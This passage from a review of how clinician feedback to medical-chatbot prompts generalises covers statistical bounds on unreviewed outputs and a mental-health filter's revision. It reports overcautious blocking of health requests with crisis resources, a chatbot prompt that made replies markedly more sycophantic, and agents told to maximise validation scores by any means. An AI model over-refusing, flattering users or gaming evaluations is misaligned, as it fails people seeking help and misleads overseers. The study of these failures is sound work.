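| New expert instructions | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 61 of 120 (50.83%) |

The two new versions have identical development scores but differ by 8.34 points on the held-out cases. The more successful rewrite gave the fault-finder general instructions to accept a valid paraphrase or direct inference, and to reject an unsupported claim instead of abstaining. Compared with the original, it fixed seven held-out answers, all cases where the panel had previously abstained, and broke none.

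Ji describes the other version as overfitted, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that 24 cases were too few. Its held-out score was only three answers below the original's, and repeated tests of the original varied by about four answers. The new expert instructions may have had no effect, and the extra correct answer in development may have been luck. Even the better version's gain over the original isn't statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives Ji tested, although a second set of 120 cases showed a similar gain of 5 points.

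When a clinical team compares prompts on 24 drafts, one extra acceptance raises a prompt's score by about 4 points, whether the edit improved the model's answers generally or the model happened to phrase one answer better. The team can't tell from the score which of these happened. Mathematical bounds can show how far the score may be from the true acceptance rate, but if two prompts tie, neither the score nor the bound identifies the better one.

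### When corrections pile up

After five rounds of review, a prompt may contain dozens of instructions, each added for a good reason. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TextReg* that such a prompt can become both too long and too specific. In their example, a model has to count objects. A rule to list the items one by one before counting them applies broadly, while a rule to count tomatoes as vegetables and not as fruits helps only if tomatoes come up.

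Fu and colleagues express the problem as a product of length and narrowness:

I(p) = |p| × (1 − s̄(p)).

Here |p| is the length of the prompt in tokens (words or pieces of words), and s̄(p) is the average relevance of its rules to the cases the system will meet, from 0 to 1. A 100-token prompt with an average relevance of 0.8 would score 20. If corrections expanded it to 300 tokens and reduced the average relevance to 0.3, it would score 210. Nobody can measure a rule's relevance to all future cases, so Fu and colleagues use the formula as a guide. Their method measures the prompt's length and asks a language model to judge whether each edit has made the rules narrower.

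Having many narrow rules can do harm in at least three ways. Models can have trouble finding and using the relevant instruction in a long prompt. A rule can also apply where its author didn't expect it to, as the BMI rule did for the woman with the lower threshold. Finally, two rules can conflict. A prompt might contain one instruction to name possible treatments and another not to raise a patient's hopes, each written after a different reviewer's complaint.

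Fu and colleagues tested their argument by optimising prompts on puzzles with three objects, using 36 training examples, and then trying the prompts on puzzles with seven. In one kind of puzzle, people swap objects and the model has to work out who ends up with what. TextGrad, an existing optimiser, lengthened its prompts from 41 to 351 tokens on average, and accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%.

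TextGrad's prompts did improve results on new three-object puzzles, from 84.5% to 89.8% in the swapping task and from 91.0% to 92.2% in a logic task. A held-out test with new cases of the same kind would therefore have given a favourable result. The loss appeared only under distribution shift. A medical equivalent might be a prompt developed on patients with one long-term condition and then used for patients with four.

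The experiment doesn't prove that the extra rules caused the loss. The three-object scores come from the model that Fu and colleagues used during optimisation, while the seven-object scores come from two other models, so the model changed as well as the puzzles. Accuracy on the harder puzzles stayed between 42% and 43.2% for most of the process and dropped only near the end. Still, Fu and colleagues' own method, which discards feedback that seems specific to one example and rewrites narrow rules as general ones, did better on the harder puzzles, reaching 47.0% accuracy with prompts of 160 tokens. Another optimiser's prompts had only 131 tokens but reached 43.9%, so length alone can't explain the difference.

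Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) observed a much larger build-up of rules with SAGE, an optimiser in which several AI agents analyse a model's errors and propose corrections. On the task of sorting financial terms into closely related categories, SAGE kept adding rules to tell the categories apart until the prompt was about 12,000 tokens long. Two simpler optimisers produced prompts of around 3,000 tokens. SAGE had the highest accuracy on the training examples but scored 76.5% on the test set, compared with 77.5% for the simplest optimiser.

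Zhu and colleagues attribute this result to the accumulated rules. However, one point is only about four answers out of 441, and the other optimiser with a short prompt scored slightly lower than SAGE, at 76.2%. The original prompt scored 70.7%. A safer conclusion is that thousands of tokens of extra rules improved the training score without a matching benefit on new cases. SAGE doesn't always write long prompts. On a task of operating everyday apps, it produced the shortest prompts of the three, because its analysis of the errors led to more precise fixes.

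### How much of the improvement is real

In Mitra and Mahmud's experiment, 13 of the 17 edited prompts did better on the test set than the prompts they replaced, so we shouldn't conclude from these failures that corrections usually fail to carry over. Validation accuracy rose in 12 runs, and test accuracy also rose in nine of them. In each of the other three, the edited prompt got one fewer test answer right. For a team with no other information, improvement on the reviewed set is a reason to expect some improvement on unreviewed outputs.

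The average gain depends heavily on two runs. On the test sets, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 23.8 points for format instructions and 26.3 for private details, more than it gained on validation. The other 15 runs gained an average of about 6.4 points on validation and 2.5 on test. In the two runs with large gains, the original prompt had left out something useful in almost every case. For format instructions, it contained only an instruction to answer the user's request, while the new prompt had the model list every requirement and check its draft against them. A first correction to a bare prompt may well carry over better than the tenth correction to a detailed one, although Mitra and Mahmud didn't test this directly.

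A study of customer support also had a favourable result, using expert feedback closer to what clinicians give. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for a model that checks support conversations at the financial company Nubank. Three analysts who knew the company's procedures labelled each conversation and explained their decisions in writing. An optimiser then used the labels and explanations to improve the prompts, which the researchers tested on a held-out 30% of the conversations.

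The optimised prompts beat the manual ones on all four checks for which Gupta and colleagues give results. On a check of how the support agent handled card-delivery data, accuracy rose from 58.07% to 73.01%. On a check of whether the agent verified what the customer had told it, the manual prompt scored 68.88%, below the 77.78% that always giving the most common answer would have scored. The optimised prompt scored 88.89%, but the test set for this check had only about 27 conversations, out of 90 in total.

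These gains are good evidence that expert feedback can improve answers the experts never read. They aren't evidence that an optimiser is better than a careful human editor, because the manual prompts were brief first attempts. The written explanations may have helped the optimiser find the general rule behind a label, as the clinician's reason did in the drug example, but the labels alone might have been enough.

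### From optimisers to clinicians

The main finding that carries over to clinicians is that a single edit can fix some unread outputs and break others, whoever suggested it. The figures don't carry over, so two-thirds of a clinical improvement won't necessarily survive, and a quarter of all answers won't necessarily change. Mitra and Mahmud's tasks mostly had one correct answer or a fixed set of requirements, which made recoveries and regressions easy to count. But a reply to a patient can become more accurate and less kind at the same time, so someone has to decide whether that is a recovery, and criteria drift may change the decision partway through the review.

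Clinicians' edits could generalise better or worse than an optimiser's. A clinician who objects to one answer often knows the general danger behind it, and can ask for a rule that covers similar cases. But Mitra and Mahmud gave their optimiser, GPT-5, every working-set answer, right or wrong, showed it what each edit had broken, and warned it against patching individual examples. A hospital team that reads a few dozen drafts and spot-checks the revised prompt has much less information to guide its edits. If someone else writes the edit, they may also miss the clinician's general point.

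Direct evidence on rules that people edit is scarce. Apart from a mental-health guardrail that its developers revised and tried on new messages, the closest case comes from a Chinese delivery company. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on rules for approving or rejecting appeals about damaged parcels. A human curator studied the errors each day and revised the rules. Ordinary code applied them, so a language model couldn't affect the results by misreading an instruction.

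The rules made the right decision in 79.6% of the 993 cases in the development benchmark and 77.3% of 1,462 held-out cases. Most appeals deserved approval, so a system that approved every one would have been right in 74.6% of the development cases and 76.6% of the held-out ones. The rules' advantage over that baseline shrank from 5 percentage points to 0.7, which is within the margin of error. The rules were still useful because they caught some appeals that deserved rejection, which a system that approves everything never does. But their combined score for catching such appeals without rejecting valid ones also fell, from 0.50 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

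Zha and colleagues also found that results on other cases can improve while the development score falls. Their rules had earlier scored 81.1% on the development benchmark. Adding rules in response to changes in the incoming cases lowered that score to 79.6% but improved results on the held-out cases and on a more recent week of appeals. A team that accepted only edits that raised the development score would have rejected the added rules.

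In the SAGE project, Zhu and colleagues used the optimiser to revise the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. Clinical experts approved or rejected every proposed prompt before any user received it, but did not edit the proposals. One approved prompt was meant to make the conversation briefer. With real users, an automated checker classified 13.78% of the chatbot's messages under this prompt as sycophantic, meaning that they flattered or agreed with the user too readily, compared with 2.72% under the existing prompt over the same period.

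The checker may have made mistakes, but it assessed both prompts the same way, so a fivefold difference is hard to dismiss. It found safety violations in slightly fewer messages under the new prompt (0.010%, compared with 0.018%), so a test for safety alone would have missed the sycophancy. Zhu and colleagues rejected the proposal because of the sycophancy, even though its effect on how many users returned the next day was acceptable.

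## What can a few acceptable outputs show about the rest?

Mitra and Mahmud could measure how much of an improvement carried over because they had held back some test cases. Many clinical teams have only the outputs that their clinicians have read. They can still use probability theory to put a limit on how bad the unread outputs might be. The simplest case is a team that has stopped editing its prompt.

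### No failures in *n* outputs

Suppose a team fixes its prompt, draws *n* cases at random from those the system will handle, and asks clinicians to judge the answers. They accept every one. Let *p* be the failure rate, the share of all the system's outputs that these clinicians would reject. If the outputs are independent of each other, the chance of *n* acceptances in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

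(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 3/n is a good shortcut, known as the rule of three.

| Outputs read, all acceptable | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

After 12 acceptable outputs, the team can't rule out that one in five of the others is unacceptable. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 12 outputs are too few to show that.

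*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on testing the tools that evaluate AI systems, reports that its evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components. It gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the false-alarm rate and compares this with a tolerance of 20% set beforehand. In *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice*, three reviewers gave full marks to all 36 of ChatGPT's answers for patients with cirrhosis. If those were answers to a random sample of such patients' questions, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 8% for the share of answers that would get less than full marks.

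A small review is very likely to miss rare failures. Raters in the diabetes study marked a major concern in about 0.7% of their ratings of the chatbot. If 0.7% of a system's outputs contain a dangerous error, the chance that 20 random outputs contain none is 0.993^20, or about 87%. The team would have to read 427 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous error.

For the same reason, a clean sheet is weak evidence that an edit has made a rare failure rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the chance of a clean sheet under two failure rates. If the rates are *p* and half of *p*, the ratio of the two chances is

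[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Suppose a team hopes that a new guardrail has halved a failure rate of 1%. It reads 20 random outputs and finds no failures. This result is 0.90 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.5%, so the odds that the rate is still 1% rather than 0.5% fall by only a tenth. A single failure among the 20 would have raised those odds by about 80%. By Kaur's calculation, the team needs 138 outputs without a failure to halve the odds and 458 to cut them to a tenth.

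### When the calculation doesn't apply

**Someone picked the cases by hand.** If a team chooses its cases for variety, as the Ohio analysts did, the upper limit doesn't apply to everyday messages. But passing hand-picked hard cases can be stronger evidence than passing random ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an unsafe system fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time, so a single pass cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. To use this calculation, a team would need to know both percentages, and it almost never does for hard cases a clinician has invented.

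**Several outputs concern the same patient.** If the model misreads a patient's record, it may get all of that patient's questions wrong. Five answers about one patient are therefore worth less than five answers about five patients. The usual correction is the *design effect*,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of outputs per patient and ρ (rho) measures how strongly their results go together. It is 0 if failures for the same patient are unrelated and 1 if the model gets either all of a patient's questions right or all of them wrong. Dividing the number of outputs by D gives the approximate number of independent outputs they are worth.

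If a team has 30 acceptable answers, five for each of six patients, and ρ is 0.5, then D is 3. The 30 answers provide as much information as about 10 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 9.5% to 26%. If ρ is 1, they provide as much as six, and the limit is 39%. The team has to take ρ from other data or assume a value, because outputs that are all acceptable contain no information about whether failures cluster.

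The upper limit on the failure rate depends heavily on which unit is counted. *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders* reports that none of 162 ratings of answers to surgical exam cases was a "critical fail", and describes this as "a meaningful safety floor". If the ratings were 162 independent outputs, the upper limit would be 1.8%. But nine graders each scored the same 18 outputs, which came from six models answering three cases each. Each model was therefore tested on only three cases, which gives an upper limit of 63%.

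With a larger sample, the upper limit can stay low even after the correction. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* reports a 0% violation rate for one setup of a clinical model working under an automated supervisor. The test used 2,935 scenarios built from 645 patient encounters, or about 4.6 per encounter. With ρ at 0.5, these are equivalent to roughly 1,060 independent scenarios, which raises the upper limit from 0.10% to 0.28%.

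Two papers illustrate the problem. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* bases its main result on 20 components, although counting each component separately under different conditions would have given 54 results and a limit of 5.4%. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which compares an automated grader with clinicians, notes that its 30 clinician assessments cover only 10 cases and that its figures do not adjust for this repetition.

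**The team tests the edit on the cases that prompted it.** Those cases are a sample of earlier failures, and the team wrote the new instruction to fix them. Even a useless edit can seem to work on them, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose four drafts were bad, but the model gets each of those questions wrong only half the time. If the team reruns them without changing anything, two will come out right on average.

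This kind of instability is common enough to matter. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times on each prompt in a safety test and compared single runs with the majority verdict. A single run differed from the majority for about 7.5% of prompts, and using three runs reduced this to 5%.

### Stopping after a good round

The upper limit also assumes that the team decided how many outputs to read before it saw any results. If the team keeps reviewing until a round looks good, it is more likely to get a good round by chance.

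Suppose the clinicians read 20 new random outputs in each round, and the team stops at the first round without a failure. Suppose also that the edits do nothing and the failure rate stays at 14%, just above the upper limit for 20 clean outputs. Each round then has about a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance of at least one clean round in five is about 22%. The team is therefore over four times as likely to be falsely reassured as the 95% confidence level implies. If it plans for at most five rounds, it can correct for this by allowing each round a 1% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises the upper limit for 20 clean outputs to 20.6%.

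This correction works only if every round uses new cases. Many teams rerun the same ones, so they test each edit on the cases whose results shaped it.

### Reusing a holdout

Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the general study of how far it can mislead. If a question is chosen before anyone sees a random sample, the sample average is usually close to the true average. That guarantee no longer holds once the analyst uses earlier answers to choose the next question, because the question may then depend on chance features of the sample.

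*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, lists checking whether to stop and "analyst-in-the-loop decisions" as forms of reuse, alongside obvious tuning. A clinical team does both when it looks at its test results and decides whether the prompt needs another round of revision.

An experiment in the same overview shows how large the effect can be even with plenty of data. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. Since the labels had no connection to the measurements, no method could predict labels in new data with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst found measurements that seemed to correlate with the label in the training set, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout set, and combined up to 500 of them into a predictor. Its accuracy was over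 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. The holdout accuracy was misleadingly high because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the measurements.

The straightforward remedy is to draw a fresh sample for every decision, but five rounds of 20 cases then require 100 cases. As an alternative, Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, a program that controls access to the holdout. When the analyst asks how well a predictor does, the program compares its results on the training set and the holdout. If they roughly agree, the analyst receives only the training result. Otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout result with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, the program stops responding. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

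Thresholdout would be of little use for a review of 20 drafts. Each draft changes the acceptance rate by 5 percentage points, so noise large enough to hide the influence of any single draft would also hide most real improvements. But its principle still applies to small reviews: the less a team learns about its holdout cases, the less it can fit the prompt to them.

Researchers disagree about how much reusing a test set hurts in practice. Dwork and colleagues' 2014 paper cites data-science competitions on the website Kaggle, where scores on a reused test set often turned out to be too high. However, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a later analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The later analysis is more systematic, so heavy reuse is probably less harmful in machine learning than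 in the theory's worst case. This is only mildly reassuring about clinician review, because Kaggle competitors get back a score, while a clinical team reads every case in full, along with a clinician's explanation of what went wrong.

### Can a short prompt overfit?

A page or two of instructions is short enough to limit memorisation somewhat, and a classical bound shows by how much.

Let R̂_S(p) again be a prompt's error rate on *N* reviewed cases and R(p) its error rate on all cases of the same kind. For one prompt fixed before anyone saw the cases, a result called Hoeffding's inequality states that the chance of a gap of ε or more between them is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). If a team has *k* such prompts, the chance that any of them has a gap that large is at most *k* times as great. Setting this total equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all *k* prompts at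 once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|R(p) − R̂_S(p)| ≤ √(ln(2k/δ) / (2N)).

With 10 prompts, 20 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound is 39 percentage points. If clinicians accept 95% of the drafts under the best prompt, the true acceptance rate could be as low as 56%. The actual gap will usually be much smaller, but the bound allows for unlucky samples of cases. Most of the 39 points come from the small number of cases, since the bound for a single prompt would be 30. Reducing the bound for 10 prompts to 5 points would take about 1,200 cases.

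The bound is useless if *k* includes every prompt the team could write. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2,500 possible prompts of 500 tokens. With 20 cases, the formula then gives a bound of about 1,200 points, but error rates can't differ by more than 100.

A team that went through five drafts can't set *k* equal to 5, because it would have written different drafts if it had seen different cases. Suppose an engineer copies all 20 questions into the prompt with their correct answers. The error on those cases drops to zero, but the error on all other cases may not change. The engineer wrote only one prompt, but it could have been any of a vast number, one for each set of 20 cases the engineer might have received. Few-shot examples taken from the reviewed set cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

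A team can respond to its cases and still keep *k* small if it limits its choices beforehand. Suppose it writes 10 optional instructions before seeing any cases, and uses the clinicians' reactions only to decide which to include. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible prompts, and the bound covers all of them however the team chooses. With 200 cases, the bound is 16 points. But the team can't add an instruction for a danger it discovers during the review, and finding such dangers is often the main reason to have clinicians there.

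### Bounds for prompts written after seeing the cases

Most successful prompts are ordinary, sensible English, which makes up a tiny fraction of all possible token strings. Three recent papers try to express this restriction mathematically or to find out what happens when it is removed.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (October 2025) gives likely prompts an advantage over unlikely ones. Before seeing the cases, the team assigns each possible prompt a probability P(p), taken from a language model's estimate of how natural the text is. A standard form of the bound is then

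R(p) ≤ R̂_S(p) + √((ln(1/P(p)) + ln(N/δ)) / (2N)).

If there are *k* equally likely prompts, ln(1/P(p)) is ln *k*, much as in the earlier formula. But a short, natural prompt has a much higher probability than a random string, so its bound is tighter. Under the paper's method, the team can also use some of its data to improve these probabilities, as long as it calculates the bound from only the remaining cases. The theorem assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population and that the score can't vary too wildly, which is true of any right-or-wrong score.

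The paper tests this on detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using up to 160 examples. For the prompt "Is this hate speech?", the best bound put the error rate at no more than 46.8%, with 90% confidence. The prompt's actual error on test data was 11.2%. A 30-word prompt, which the optimiser chose for accuracy alone, had a lower training error (8.7%, compared with 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1%). Its bound for 160 examples was 95%. The test results are too close to show that the short prompt was better. But if the bound for a 30-word prompt is 95%, a review of similar size would give no useful guarantee for a page of clinical guardrails.

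Bertran and colleagues (June 2026) use compression instead. If a team could pass on everything it learned from its cases in a message of at most *B* tokens, from a vocabulary of size *V*, then whatever someone else builds from that message has a gap of at most

√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2N)).

This assumes independent cases from one population, a score between 0 and 1, and a limit *B* chosen in advance. The second builder must also get information about the cases only through the message. That condition could fail if, for example, a language model's training data included the cases.

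To test the idea, Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, guided by scores from a validation set. Another agent summarised each strategy in 32 tokens, and a fresh agent with no access to the validation set tried to reproduce the result from that summary. In 38 of 41 attempts, its result was within 5% of the original or better. The researchers then gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Of 102 points where an agent reached a new best score, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the holdout score. None of those 38 gains could be reproduced when the strategy was compressed into a 128-token prompt.

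The agents were training models rather than writing instructions for a medical chatbot, so applying this to clinicians is a guess. But it suggests a practical check. If an engineer who has never seen the reviewed drafts can write an equally good prompt from a sentence or two of clinical advice, the improvement probably didn't depend on quirks of those drafts.

The bound is too loose for small reviews, since even a 32-token message and 20 cases give a figure above 100 points. The same argument is much more useful when applied to the feedback a team receives from testing. In another experiment, agents that learned only whether each new model beat the best so far did as well as agents that saw exact scores. Suppose a clinical team tries five prompts on 200 hidden cases and learns only whether each prompt beat the best so far. The first prompt has nothing to beat, so there are at most 16 possible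 sequences of yes-or-no results and 16 prompts the team could end up testing. The gap is then at most about 13 points, compared with 10 for a single prompt fixed in advance. This guarantee no longer holds if anyone on the team reads the hidden answers.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (September), make no use of natural wording and ask only how prompt length relates to the number of cases. For a vocabulary of *T* tokens, their bound covers every prompt of up to *L* tokens:

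gap ≤ (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N.

The bound assumes a fixed model and independent cases from one distribution, and it counts a case as a success if the model gives the reference answer a high enough probability. That scoring rule suits a yes-or-no question better than a reply to a patient, which could have many good wordings. The bound shrinks once the number of cases is much larger than the prompt's length in tokens, but the number needed is impractical. With a 500-token prompt and the vocabulary of 100,000 used above, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points would take over four million cases.

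Yu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no bound can avoid this dependence on length. In the model they construct, each short string acts as a code that produces correct answers for only one particular set of cases. With 20 cases and the same vocabulary, nine tokens are enough for a gap of at least 95 points, so even a short text can overfit in principle. But nobody designed the models in hospitals to respond to such codes, and a 500-token prompt isn't necessarily overfitted just because it was tested on fewer than 500 cases. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on length alone, so the team needs either some restriction on how it writes prompts or a set of cases it hasn't used.

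### Kinds of case outside the sample

All of these bounds assume that the reviewed cases and the future ones come from the same population. Even then, a sample can miss whole kinds of case by chance. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies how frequent the most common missing kind could be. If there are *M* known kinds, a simple 95% upper limit on that frequency after *n* random cases is ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*.

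Suppose a clinic lists 50 kinds of message that patients send, and its reviewers read 30 random messages. Some kinds will be missing, and under the formula, any missing kind could make up as much as 23% of all messages. The clinic would have to read 691 messages to lower that limit to 1%. If it can't list the kinds beforehand and there may be any number of them, Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful limit can be calculated from the number of messages read alone. They instead base the limit on the pattern of kinds seen so far.

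The upper limit does not apply to kinds of messages that the sampling could never have reached. Suppose clinicians accept 300 random answers from a clinic that treats only adults, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1%. The hospital then extends the chatbot to its children's clinic, and a tenth of the messages now concern children. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%, because none of the 300 answers rules out the chatbot getting every question about a child wrong. Reading another 3,000 answers about adults would lower that figure by less than one percentage point.

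## What happened when a guardrail written by clinicians was revised and tested on new messages?

Lyu and colleagues revised their mental-health filter, then compared the old and new versions on 500 health prompts. These prompts had played no part in the revision and were unlike the messages that the filter's two clinicians had labelled. The new version agreed with the clinicians more often on the messages they had labelled, but it blocked more than twice as many replies as the old one on the 500 prompts.

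### How the filter reaches a verdict

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracts fifteen facts from a single message and the chatbot's reply. Seven are about the message, such as how distressed the writer is, and eight are about the reply, such as whether it names a medicine. A text search supplies the sixteenth, whether the reply contains 988 or 911 (the US numbers for the suicide lifeline and emergency services). Ordinary code then applies four checks.

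| Check | When it fires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resource | The message signals a crisis or the conversation concerns self-injury, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | Blocks the reply and gives crisis resources |
| Referral | The person's state is at least moderately serious, and the reply doesn't suggest seeing a licensed professional | Keeps the reply and adds a referral line |
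| Medication | The reply names a medicine and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Blocks the reply |
| Non-reinforcement | The conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numerical target or affirms the behaviour | Blocks the reply |

A message counts as a crisis if it contains thoughts of harming oneself or someone else, steps towards doing so, acute distress, a mention of lethal means, or a question about quantities of medication. Otherwise, its severity is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for difficulty in functioning. If a message triggers several checks, a block takes priority over a referral.

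Some of the rules are deliberately blunt. A reply that warns "1,200 calories is too low" fails the fourth check because it contains a number, and the clinicians chose to keep that rule.

The model can also leave a fact undetermined, and the code then assumes the more dangerous value. It treats an undetermined crisis signal as present, an undetermined level of distress as high, and an undetermined referral as missing. So if the model doesn't determine whether a writer is in acute distress, the filter treats the message as a crisis and blocks any reply that doesn't include 988 or 911.

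Lyu and colleagues, not the clinicians, designed this uncertainty policy and wrote the questions the model answers. The policy is easy to defend if undetermined facts are rare, because missing a suicidal message is much worse than showing someone a phone number they don't need.

### The revision

In a pilot round of labelling, a message about self-injury showed that the first check didn't make clear whether harm to oneself included injuring oneself without any wish to die. One clinician decided in writing that a reply in a conversation about self-injury must contain a crisis resource, but that disordered eating alone doesn't trigger this requirement. Lyu and colleagues added self-injury to the rules as a trigger.

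The team also tightened two definitions. A message now counted as showing acute distress only if it had signs such as absolute hopelessness or having no support, and only if these concerned the writer's life or self. "I can't take it anymore" would count if it was about life, but not if it was about a breakup. Difficulty in functioning now counted only if the message linked it to the writer's symptoms or state of mind. Because the language model decides whether a message meets these definitions, the team had to reword the questions put to the model as well as the rules.

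The clinicians had labelled 94 messages and marked 18 as relevant to the crisis check. In the percentages below, *sensitivity* is the share of those 18 messages that set off the crisis signal, and *specificity* is the share of the other 76 that didn't.

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present in the 18 relevant messages (sensitivity) | 17 (94.4%) | 15 (83.3%) |
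| Signal absent from the 76 other messages (specificity) | 21 (27.6%) | 46 (60.5%) |

The original version had classified nearly three-quarters of the other messages as crises, so its definitions badly needed narrowing. The revision produced 25 fewer false alarms but missed two more of the 18 relevant messages. The filter may still have blocked the replies to those two, because the new self-injury trigger works independently of the crisis signal. The sample is also very small. If the 18 messages were a random sample, detecting 15 of them would be compatible with a true sensitivity of about 61% to 94%.

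### The new prompts

The 500 held-out prompts came from *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection designed to provoke over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,306 harmful health requests and had a language model rewrite them in neutral or scientific language. They kept a rewritten prompt if at least four of seven moderation models classed it as harmless. One prompt in the collection asks for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which seems to mean recolouring pictures of skin to suggest a growth that isn't there. Half of the 30 models Zhang and colleagues tested refused it.

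Lyu and colleagues' filter blocked 30 of the 500 replies (6.0%) before the revision and 80 (16.0%) after it. The 95% interval for the increase is 6.9 to 13.4 percentage points, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The revised filter also added a referral line to 364 replies, leaving 56 unchanged. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the revised filter isn't ready for users.

Some of the blocks may have been correct, because Zhang and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve the original intention, and someone who wants to fake a skin image may well intend harm. But 66 of the 80 blocks were the kind that gives crisis resources, such as a suicide lifeline, which is an odd response to a request about skin images.

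Blocking a reply may not always be the cautious choice, because an unnecessary block can do harm, depending on who receives it. Zhang and colleagues point out that people whose health questions are repeatedly refused may turn to less reliable sources. Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a sudden scripted refusal can feel like rejection to someone already distressed and discourage them from seeking help again. Their evidence is thin, mainly psychological theory and users' own accounts, but *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental-health professionals experience chatbot refusals, also treats added distress as something designers should try to prevent.

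### Where the extra blocks came from

Lyu and colleagues had stored the facts extracted with both versions of the model's questions, so they could apply either set of rules to either set of facts without running the model again.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the old questions | 30 blocked | Only one of the 500 outcomes changed |
| Facts from the new questions | 74 blocked | 80 blocked |

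Applying the new rules to the old facts made almost no difference. The new facts produced 44 of the 50 additional blocks even under the old rules, and the other six appeared only when the team combined the new facts with the new rules. The increase therefore came mainly from rewording the model's questions, not from the clinicians' new trigger.

The trigger's effect also depended on how the questions were worded. In a separate sample of 294 mental-health conversations, the trigger changed 5 outcomes with the old facts and 42 with the new ones.

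Most of the damage on the held-out prompts came from 56 conversations. Under the new wording, the model left acute distress undetermined in all 56 and answered in a format the software couldn't read. A repair program fixed the format, but acute distress was still undetermined, so the filter treated each conversation as a crisis and blocked all 56 replies. The old version had blocked only one of them. In the other 444 conversations, the number of blocks fell from 29 (6.5%) to 24 (5.4%).

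The narrower definition of distress therefore led, unexpectedly, to more blocking. Perhaps the model could easily answer "no" to the old question when a prompt was about skin images. To answer the new one, it has to look for particular signs of distress and work out what they concern, and a prompt about skin images contains no evidence about either. This explanation is a guess. Lyu and colleagues note that their questions don't specify whether a lack of evidence means "none" or "undetermined", and they haven't tested how much this omission matters.

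A team that discarded the 56 badly formatted answers as technical failures would have concluded that the revision *reduced* blocking. The same model had formatting trouble in related work on labelling training data, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), where its output was unusable for 8 of 200 prompts, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. Unreadable answers can evidently cluster in the cases that matter most, so leaving them out of a safety evaluation is risky.

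The uncertainty policy also caused much of the harm. When Lyu and colleagues reran the rules on the new facts but treated undetermined facts as harmless, blocks fell from 80 to 24 and referral lines from 364 to 5. Sending every conversation with an undetermined fact to a human reviewer would have required reviewing 431 of the 500 conversations.

In the 294 mental-health conversations, which included the 94 labelled messages, treating undetermined facts as harmless changed only two outcomes. Human review would have been needed for 42 of them (14%), compared with 86% of the held-out conversations. The policy had almost no downside on the kind of message the clinicians had been reading, so they could have labelled many more such messages without discovering the problem. Lyu and colleagues later told the clinicians about the measured downside, and the clinicians kept the policy.

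### Why the fault was traceable

If the same guardrail had been a paragraph in a system prompt, the team would have seen more refusals after the edit, but finding the cause would have been much harder. A model that reads the instructions and writes the reply in one step produces no separate list of facts that the team could combine with an older set of rules. The team could have removed the new sentences one at a time and rerun all 500 prompts, but each removal might also have changed how the model interpreted the remaining sentences.

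Explicit rules also let each part of the problem go to the person who can fix it. An engineer can reword the question about acute distress without changing what the clinicians decided about self-injury. If the facts are correct but a rule blocks a reply the clinicians consider safe, the clinicians need to reconsider the rule.

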